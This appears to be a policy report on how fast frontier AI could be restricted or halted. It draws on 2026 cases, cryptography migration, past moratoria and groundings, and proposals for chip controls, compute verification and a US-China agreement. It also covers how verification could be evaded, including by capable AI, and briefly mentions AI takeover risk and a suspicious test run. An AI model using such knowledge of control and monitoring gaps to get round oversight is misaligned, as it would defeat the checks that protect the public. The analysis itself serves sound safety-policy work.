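Anthropic tried to use Claude Mythos Preview to protect other people's systems before attackers had a similar model. It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving the model to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

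Anthropic could easily restrict the release because it controlled access to the model, but repairing the software took longer. After a model finds a flaw, someone has to confirm it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else, and then every user has to install it. When Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws the model had found.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards over its cyber abilities. Defenders therefore had 63 days before a model of that class went on general sale. Counting from Anthropic's first internal use in February gives 105 days, but few defenders could have known about the model then. The time was useful to a large cloud company with its own security staff, but a hospital or water utility that updates its software once a year would have gained little from it.

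How long such a head start lasts also depends on competitors. If the best open-weight models are only several months behind, attackers will get similar abilities within that time, whatever Anthropic does with its own model. Glasswing is therefore a good way to use a short lead, but each new advance in hacking ability would require another round of repairs.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

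The December 2026 findings are a better test of early preparation because the underlying protection had taken decades to develop. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message but only the holder of a secret key can open it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the main ones. Nobody had such a machine, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacement methods in December 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months later.

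On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and do not affect the NIST standards. The companies had first told the US government and agreed with it on what to publish and when. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods. They have also withheld the dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't measure how long the government and the companies took to respond.

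On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. According to gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the agency's reasons were that delay exposes sensitive information, raises costs and disrupts critical systems. The same day, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft endorsed a faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Their support matters because they run so much of the internet that when they change their systems, many customers get the new protection with little effort.

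Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, at most seven months after the announcement, and to switch critical systems sooner. If they succeed, much of the original schedule must have reflected low priority rather than technical need. Other organisations will find it harder, especially those with old equipment that is hard to update. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, the NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The agency added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and no later change can protect what they have copied.

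None of this would be possible by 2027 without the finished standards. If NIST had started only in December 2026 and taken as long as it actually did, it would have finished in August 2034. The standards were ready because people had prepared for quantum computers, and those standards proved useful against a different danger.

That was partly luck, because AI could also find weaknesses in the new methods, even though they rely on different mathematics from the old ones. Two of the three NIST standards depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic has recently published papers on lattice cryptography that it describes as unrelated to the December findings. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can change algorithms and should not rely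 on any single one. This follows Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that are easy to correct. An organisation that builds systems this way does most of the work once and can make the next switch faster.

The companies used the case to defend testing models for dangerous abilities, since finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is strong in this case because defenders already had a replacement. A laboratory that discovered an equally serious weakness with no known remedy would have to keep it secret for years, and such a secret may not last that long. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that rumours of an AI breakthrough against encryption were circulating among industry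 insiders the weekend before the NSA spoke.

### What people can add in days, months and years

| Safeguard | Time it took | What people already had |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a hosted model | Under five hours from the legal order | Control of every copy of the weights |
| Limiting a new model to chosen users | Immediate, if chosen before release | Access controls and willing partners |
| Adding a filter for a known jailbreak | Within 19 days for Fable 5 | Working classifiers and staff who knew them |
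| Moving to ASL-3 safeguards | About 7 months from the published outline | An agreed threshold and earlier research |
| Switching one company's cryptography | Up to 7 months planned | Finished standards |
| Passing a state transparency law | 12 months, or 23 from the first bill | Company frameworks to build on |
| Applying EU duties to general-purpose models | 51 months | An EU legislative process already under way |
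| Writing new cryptographic standards | 92 months | Decades of mathematical research |
| Reaching SL5 security for weights | Unknown; not possible in 2024 | Some of the necessary methods |

The quick safeguards depend on slower work done earlier. Anthropic could retrain a filter in less than three weeks because it had spent years developing classifiers. If someone had stolen Fable 5's weights, withdrawing the model in an evening would not have stopped the thief from using it, and it would have been too late to improve security.

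An alarm that gives eight months of warning leaves enough time for the measures in the first five rows, if people start at once and their earlier work is sound, but not for the slower measures. Work on a rule that takes 51 months to apply would have to start 43 months before such an alarm, when no test could yet show the danger. Governments and companies would have to begin that work based on a forecast and accept that some of it may prove unnecessary.

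Preparing protections that are useful under many different forecasts can limit wasted effort. A secure data centre can protect whichever model needs it, and a regulator with trained staff can apply thresholds written later. Exact thresholds and filters are better left until testers know more, because they are quick to change.

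## Moratoria, groundings and late safety fixes in other fields

People have stopped promising or profitable technologies before. In 1974, biologists agreed to put off some experiments in genetic engineering. Japan switched off all its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The US government stopped paying for certain virus research in 2014, and aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. These cases show which parts of a halt tend to be slow, and what made the quick ones possible.

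### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into E. coli, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, several scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The academy turned to the biochemist Paul Berg, who had already held off further work on his own recombinant molecules because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe.

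Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the moratorium.

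The AI employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 outnumbered Berg's group by about a hundred to one, but they asked for less. Berg's group promised to stop first and described the experiments precisely enough that any biologist could tell whether a planned one was covered.

The moratorium lasted seven months in its original form. On 24 February 1975, a four-day meeting of 155 people began at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with 51 participants from institutions outside the United States and 21 from the press. Participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. An overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to go ahead, provided every experiment had adequate containment.

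The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Scientists had begun designing safer bacteria in unscheduled workshops at Asilomar, so during the pause they were learning how to make the research safer. OceanGate would have needed to do the same before diving again.

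Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Because the guidelines allowed for changes, the false alarm caused only a short delay and some extra precautions. Congress passed no law on the subject, but NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

Nobody could check on laboratories that wanted to hide their work. In those years the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme behind a civilian front, which went on to use genetic engineering. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists who work openly will keep a voluntary agreement with one another, but it doesn't show that such an agreement can restrain a secret state programme.

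### A 12-month pause that lasted 38 months

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, but in 2012 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that flu researchers responded with a voluntary moratorium that lasted about a year. In the summer of 2014, US federal laboratories had a series of accidents. These did not involve gain-of-function experiments, but they undermined confidence that even good laboratories could contain a dangerous virus.

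On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) put this into effect the same day. Work already under way was harder to stop. According to a question-and-answer sheet from the U.S. Government (2014), researchers on government contracts had stopped, but the pause was voluntary for those on grants. NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists running them to assess whether the pause applied to their experiments.

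The US funding pause on high-risk virus research ultimately covered 21 projects. NIH later let 10 of them go ahead through case-by-case exemptions, its director, Francis Collins, told reporters, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause also affected US-funded research abroad, and the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had to put approved bird flu studies on hold.

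Officials had planned a 12-month review, but NIH did not lift the pause until 19 December 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services then began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The NSABB Working Group, which advised the government, had gone further in its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), urging it to consider ways of overseeing all such research in the country, whoever paid for it.

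The new safeguard turned out to be weak. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had reviewed only three proposals in about five years, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Funding agencies had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. But *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that nobody had defined that phrase, so agencies could interpret it differently. HHS had still not fixed this by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

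By then a second pause was under way. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that President Trump ordered it on 5 May 2025 and gave officials 120 days to put a better policy in place. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. Agencies then had another 180 days to write their own guidance, and the suspension continues until they have done so and set up the new reviews. In both pauses, officials took more than three times as long as planned to agree on a replacement policy.

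The 2026 policy corrects some of the earlier faults. A federally funded researcher whose experiment turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function work must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Reviewers may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. But stopping privately funded research would still require new legislation. The policy also generally allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, as long as nobody in a country or institution of concern takes part. A White House group will monitor how AI changes that kind of research.

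### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases an automatic flight-control system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grounded the model on 13 March.

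The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 Max three days after the second crash but 135 days after the first. More than 40 countries had already acted, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. Earlier that day, the FAA was still insisting it had "no basis" for a grounding, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some of the FAA's own engineers had recommended grounding the 737 Max because the two crashes looked alike. One had drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but managers never reviewed it because it lacked detailed flight data, according to Airlinerwatch (2023). Press accounts of the inspector general's report differed. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* presents the decision in its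 headline as overruling the engineers, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* describes officials who were waiting for better data. In both accounts, the aircraft kept flying while the evidence was incomplete. On-call staff at OpenAI also defaulted to continuing on 27 June 2026, when they let a suspicious test run on.

The FAA changed its mind on evidence that fell short of proof. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new information from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking, which together pointed to a possible shared cause of the two crashes that needed investigation. Once officials had decided, the grounding took effect almost immediately. Aircraft in the air could finish their flights but not take off again, and an airline that disobeyed could lose its right to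 operate. Congress had long before given the FAA power to issue such orders, so officials did not have to look for a legal basis.

Making the aircraft safe took 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that investigators and regulators identified. Boeing rewrote the flight-control software to use two computers at once. The FAA audited the code, tested how the software behaved when parts failed, and flew the aircraft. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new pilot training. The FAA said repeatedly that it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline". It lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, and American Airlines resumed flights on 29 December, according to Law360's *Aviation Watch*.

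The repair fixed the fault behind the crashes, but Boeing had other problems. In April 2021, it advised airlines to take some of the aircraft out of service again because of an electrical problem (FAA, 2021). In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft "within hours", faster than it had acted after the two distant crashes. This may be largely because a hole in the side of an aircraft is easier to interpret than those crashes were, though the regulator had also learned how dangerous it could be to wait.

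### Japan's reactors

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically within seconds of the earthquake, as designed, but shutdown alone was not enough to make the plant safe. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, and all three reactors melted down because the tsunami had knocked out the power for cooling.

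Japan's 54 reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, all shut down within 14 months of the tsunami, though no single order closed them. On 6 May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant to stop its reactors because of the earthquake risk there. He had no legal power to insist, but the company complied within eight days. Elsewhere, operators had to stop each reactor for a routine inspection about every 13 months. After the disaster, national and local politicians would not agree to restarts, so the reactors went off one by one. The last closed on 5 May 2012.

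Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again between July 2012 and September 2013 because the government feared power shortages. Meanwhile, Japan set up a new regulator, which issued stricter standards in July 2013. Operators had to plan for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, install more backup power and cooling, and build a separate emergency control facility in case of a terrorist attack. The first reactor restarted under these rules in August 2015, 53 months after the Fukushima disaster. By the end of 2025, 14 reactors had restarted, and owners had decided to scrap 21 of the original 54.

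The regulator gave operators extra time for the anti-terrorism facilities but enforced the deadline. In March 2020, the first reactor to restart had to shut down again because its facility was late. Retrofitting worked, but slowly, and the owners of many older reactors judged it not worth the money.

Japan could manage without nuclear power because its utilities had gas, oil and coal plants to fall back on. They imported much more fuel, and large customers in the Tokyo area had to cut their electricity use by 15% in the summer of 2011. These measures were expensive, but Japan mostly avoided blackouts.

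### Where the time went

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The same summer as the experiment | About a year | At once, by consent | Trust between colleagues |
| Gain-of-function research | Public alarm in 2012, then accidents in summer 2014 | A few months after the accidents | New funding at once; existing grants by consent | Researchers assessed their own projects |
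| 737 MAX in the US | A second crash, 132 days after the first | Three days | As soon as each aircraft landed | Airports and flight tracking |
| Japan's reactors | At once | No single decision | Almost 14 months | Inspectors and the electricity grid |

Carrying out the stop was the quick part wherever someone gave a clear order or the people doing the work agreed with stopping. This matches the Fable 5 and OpenAI cases of 2026. Carrying out the stop was the longest part only in Japan, because the country mostly waited for reactors to reach their next inspection. The Hamaoka case suggests that utilities could have shut the reactors down in weeks if the country could have replaced the electricity that quickly.

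Two of the four stops began only after people had died, and the 2014 pause followed accidents. The biologists in 1974 acted although no harm had occurred, but they also depended least on what they were giving up. According to the abstract of the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, the new methods had not yet had any practical application.

### How far AI resembles these cases

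| What made a stop easier | Where it helped | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few people to persuade | Recombinant DNA; 21 virus projects; one aircraft maker | A few leading companies, but many other developers with open-weight models |
| A body that can withdraw permission | The FAA; NIH, through its funding | No general licence to withdraw; export controls worked on a company that obeyed |
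| Equipment that outsiders can see | Aircraft and reactors | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Substitutes | Other aircraft; gas and coal plants | Older models for customers; little for a company trying to stay ahead |
| Few people who depend on it | Recombinant DNA | Businesses and the public already rely on it |
| A danger that nobody can copy | Aircraft and reactors | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |

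Halting one hosted AI model, such as Fable 5, most resembles grounding the 737 MAX, because a single company controls the model and customers can replace it with something else. A halt to frontier research is more like the halt to gain-of-function research, which is a less encouraging precedent. The government had to define the dangerous part of a wider field, rely on researchers to classify their own experiments, and leave out privately funded work. AI companies pay for their own research, so a government could not stop it by withholding grants.

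Unlike aircraft and reactors, AI models and microbes can both spread by copying. Biologists in the 1970s worried about bacteria multiplying outside the laboratory, so they used strains that could barely survive there. A comparable protection for AI would be weights that run only on approved machines, but companies can't yet rely on this. Halting AI after the weights have spread would be more like trying to recall a released microbe than grounding a fleet of aircraft.

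Competition between countries also works differently for AI. Any country that banned the 737 MAX immediately protected people in its own airspace, whatever other countries did, so each regulator had a reason to act alone. China and other countries acted before the United States, and the growing number of bans put pressure on the FAA to follow. A country that stops its own AI companies, however, remains exposed to models built elsewhere.

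Supporters of an AI treaty know that their precedents are imperfect. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) uses arms control and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, to show that a halt would not be unheard of. He warns against taking them as proof that it would be easy. He points out that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that far fewer people see AI as dangerous. He also compares the roughly $10 billion market for the banned chemicals with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The first figure measures sales and the second measures what investors think a company is worth, but even his cautious estimate makes the AI industry about 30 times larger than the market for the chemicals.

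Scher also sees two features that favour a halt. First, he estimates that about three factories make the essential part of all advanced AI chips, which would be fewer sites to watch than Japan had nuclear plants. Second, he argues that no country would have reason to want a misaligned superintelligence, because it would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals. Only governments that already accept his view of the risk would find the second argument persuasive.

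Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with electricity and the internet, which could not be halted the way aircraft can be grounded. That comparison fits a general shutdown of AI, which would be like turning off a utility that people rely on. But a halt to training new frontier models would leave existing services running, so it would be closer to refusing permission for a new type of aircraft.

Japan's inspections suggest one way to make deciding faster. A reactor that had stopped for inspection could restart only if people agreed, so disagreement kept it off, whereas disagreement at the FAA in March 2019 kept the aircraft flying. AI would have the same default as Japan's reactors if permission to train or use a frontier model expired unless somebody renewed it. Anthropic's wait does this on a small scale, but the model becomes available after 14 days even without agreement.

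Restarting safely would be harder for AI than for aircraft. When the FAA lifted its grounding order, about 390 MAX jets were in storage and Boeing had about 450 more built but undelivered, according to FlightGlobal. The jets did not become more dangerous during the 20-month review. If one AI company stopped for that long while its rivals' models doubled in ability every four months, those models would be 32 times as capable by the end, and the company would be under pressure to restart long before then.

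## Engineering studies of a wider halt

Nobody has stopped frontier AI development across several companies or countries, so there are no measurements of how long it would take. The evidence is plans and a few prototypes, and most of the detailed plans come from people who want a slowdown or a halt. MIRI uses "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects and check that none continued elsewhere. A halt is one way of using it. MIRI thinks this infrastructure could take years to build, and argues that people who disagree about a halt can still agree to build the off switch.

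Many of the mechanisms for a wider halt are meant for checking on rivals. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

### Why the plans start with chips

Ideas spread easily and researchers can work almost anywhere, but only a few companies, including Taiwan's TSMC, can make specialised AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the supply chain. The most advanced chips require a 200-ton lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Copying the whole chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade.

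The chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Each uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and the heat it gives off. A government could put the data centre inside a mountain and run it on diesel generators, but by the book's calculation, 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty.

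### Which controls are ready

Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that could help governments restrict training, post-training or inference. They rate 15 as technologically ready and 12 as needing significant work. The other eight have no working prototype. The table sorts some of the measures by their main use, though many have more than one use.

| What authorities want to restrict | Ready in July 2025 | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
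|---|---|---|---|
| Training of new models | Compute limits; inspections of data centres | Moving chips to declared sites; chips that can only do inference | Usage limits built into chips |
| Post-training of existing models | Limits on publishing weights | Bans on particular kinds of research | Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |
| Inference with existing models | Access for chosen users only; controls at data centres | Stronger protection for weights | Models that run only on approved hardware; monitoring of personal computers |

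"Ready" here means that no technical obstacle remains. Espionage and tracking leading researchers are both rated ready, though either could be highly controversial politically.

Controls on inference may have to reach much smaller sites than controls on training, because running a model can take far fewer chips.

One plan that Barnett and colleagues assess would stop the production of new AI chips. Rival states could check each other's compliance fairly easily, because a closed factory uses little electricity and looks idle from above. Barnett and colleagues think the plan could delay dangerous AI by decades if the chips needed to build it do not exist yet. That condition becomes less likely to hold the longer the factories keep running, and the plan would not by itself stop anyone from training on chips already sold.

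### From an order to idle machines

Authorities would first have to find the machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, since intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. Smaller clusters would take longer to find. Authorities could look for them using sales records, electricity use, compulsory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers.

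Whoever orders a halt would then have to reach someone at each site with the authority to stop the work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that companies, cloud providers and government agencies rehearse emergencies together and arrange for outside experts in advance. A drill would show who can be reached by phone at night, which matters because the order would have to reach dozens of operators at once.

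An operator can easily stop a job if it knows which one to stop. But the same chips can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warn that countries without prepared checks might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily. Better monitoring would therefore make a halt less disruptive as well as easier to verify.

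Operators must also secure every copy of the weights, including saved checkpoints, or someone could restart the model elsewhere. OpenAI missed a copy in July 2026 even though it was searching its own systems.

Essential services that rely on a model need a substitute before anyone switches it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one component may not stop the wider process, which can involve several organisations and outputs people have already acted on. Shutting down a model that schedules hospital deliveries, for example, doesn't cancel the wrong orders it has already placed, and may stop the hospital's correct orders from being placed.

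| Step | Best available figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the large sites | Days or weeks | Estimate |
| Register and consolidate smaller clusters | 120 days | Deadline in a draft agreement |
| Reach every operator | None | No measurement |
| Stop the jobs | Under 5 hours for one hosted product; 6 days for one internal model family | Measured at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Secure every copy | At least 4 more days to find a missed checkpoint | Measured at OpenAI |
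| Move essential services to a substitute | None | No measurement |
| Verify a wide halt | None | No measurement |

Adding up the rows would give a false sense of precision, because some steps can overlap and the missing ones could be the longest. The figures also leave out the time governments need to reach an agreement. If an alarm gave eight months of warning, a 120-day registration would fit if governments already had an agreement ready, but it might not if they only began negotiating then.

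### A draft agreement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. It measures groups of chips in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
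|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP but within those limits | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

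The chip limit supports the training limits:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second from each chip)

Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do modest research, but would need a long time to train a banned model.

The upper limit on training compute is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by ability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a low limit to leave room for error.

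Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them to declared sites. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours. If waiting would be dangerous, a technical body could tighten the limits immediately for up to 30 days, without a round of negotiation first. The United States and China could each veto its decisions, however.

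The ban on large training runs has no 120-day grace period, so for the first four months each side would have to rely heavily on its own intelligence gathering to judge whether the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with the biggest sites, declaring those with more than 100,000 H100s within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30, but this would give owners of smaller clusters longer to hide them.

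The authors acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they describe a gradual path that starts with hotlines and information exchanges. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, has published an argument against treating the current US–China dialogue on AI risk as an arms-control negotiation. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an incident sooner, but neither could use it to check that the other had stopped training.

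### Checking how people use the chips

A register shows where chips are, but not what they are doing. One way to control their use is to build a licence into each chip, so that it stops working unless several governments keep renewing their approval. Scher and colleagues mention this option, along with "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. An expiring licence could make a halt much faster to carry out, because nobody would have to find the chip or persuade its owner to turn it off. It would also make stopping the default if governments disagreed, as Japan's inspections did for its reactors.

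These controls are not close to ready. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that controls good enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months. Companies would then have to build the controls into new chips, which could take about four years, or retrofit existing chips, which Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two years if governments were already tracking them. Developing the stronger controls and retrofitting chips with them would therefore take three to seven years.

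Until then, inspectors could monitor chips from outside. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables could allow a data centre to serve customers while making large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use and heat, or rerun a sample of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which:

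1. Devices called network taps record the data that passes between machines.
2. The operator commits to the records, so that nobody can change them later without detection.
3. Inspectors choose some records at random.
4. Computers cut off from outside networks check the chosen records.

Inspectors can reduce their work by rerunning a random sample of the recorded jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the records don't match what the operator declared. If inspectors rerun 300 jobs, their chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%, so they would need a larger sample. Inspectors can't use this method to check machines that have no taps.

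Small prototypes existed by the summer of 2026. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering company's pilot, which is meant to combine network taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including the failures. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) calls those working on the technology "a small group of engineers". The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so much work would remain even after a successful test on one rack.

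Several imperfect checks may be enough to verify an agreement if a cheater has to get past all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 methods, grouped into six layers, that use tools such as on-chip functions, network taps and analogue sensors. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can resist a highly capable AI. A system that catches people cheating today could therefore fail if a later model helps them.

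AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to staff, buildings, code, messages and records of how the chips are used. Companies already keep most of these records. The article compares the inspections to those in which Americans and Russians visited each other's military bases to count warheads.

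The disagreement is largely about secrecy. Most of the technical projects try to prove a narrow claim, such as that certain chips are doing only inference, without exposing a company's methods. AI Frontiers replies that spies can already steal those methods, so inspections would reveal little more. That may be true of companies, but governments will be much less willing to open military data centres. The draft agreement lets inspectors use lighter checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier for governments to accept but gives them less assurance that others are complying.

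### Pacing American companies first

A domestic slowdown avoids the hardest part of verification because one government has authority over all the companies. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose one with little setup time, relying on outside auditors with extensive access to each company. They describe four options and would start with the simplest.

| Option | Example limit |
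|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use 100% of their compute to serve outside customers |
| Compute shares | At least 70% serves customers and at least 25% goes to safety research that companies publish |
| Older models for AI research | Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Risk cap | Each company creates less than a 1% existential risk per month |

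The compute shares would leave at most 5% for work on capabilities. Regulators may struggle to distinguish that work from safety research, so companies would have to publish almost everything they did with the safety share. If a company secretly used that share to improve capabilities, its rivals could read the research it had paid for.

The nine-month rule is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. It has the greatest effect when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the newest one. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research may find the rule easier to accept, since they would expect it to have little effect.

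The risk cap comes closest to what Lifland and colleagues want, but it depends on assessors' judgement and is much looser than it first appears. If three companies each created a 1% risk every month, the combined risk after 18 months would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. Lifland and colleagues chose the 1% figure for a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover and regulation cuts that risk to around 40%. They note that the FAA allows a catastrophic failure in an aircraft at most once in a billion flight hours.

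Even the pause has gaps, because companies could generate training data in advance and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. Lifland and colleagues recommend trying out the rules before an emergency, starting with a requirement to spend 5–20% of compute on safety.

Chinese competition limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months but expect catching up to take about a year, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. Either period is long enough for the 120-day registration, but not for developing secure chips.

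### What would escape

A halt could not recall model weights that developers have already published. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would limit post-training enough to prevent large changes to these models, but small changes can matter too. Researchers have tuned capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, probably using far less compute than the agreement would monitor.

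How much of a problem hidden chips pose depends on how many there are. The next table applies the training-time formula to H100s running at half speed, assuming no failed runs and no loss of efficiency as clusters grow.

| Size of cluster | Chance of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | Small enough to need no monitoring | 2 years | 6 years |
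| 100 chips | May be quite difficult below this size | 117 days | 350 days |
| 1,000 chips | Unclear | 12 days | 35 days |
| 10,000 chips | Likely | 28 hours | 3.5 days |

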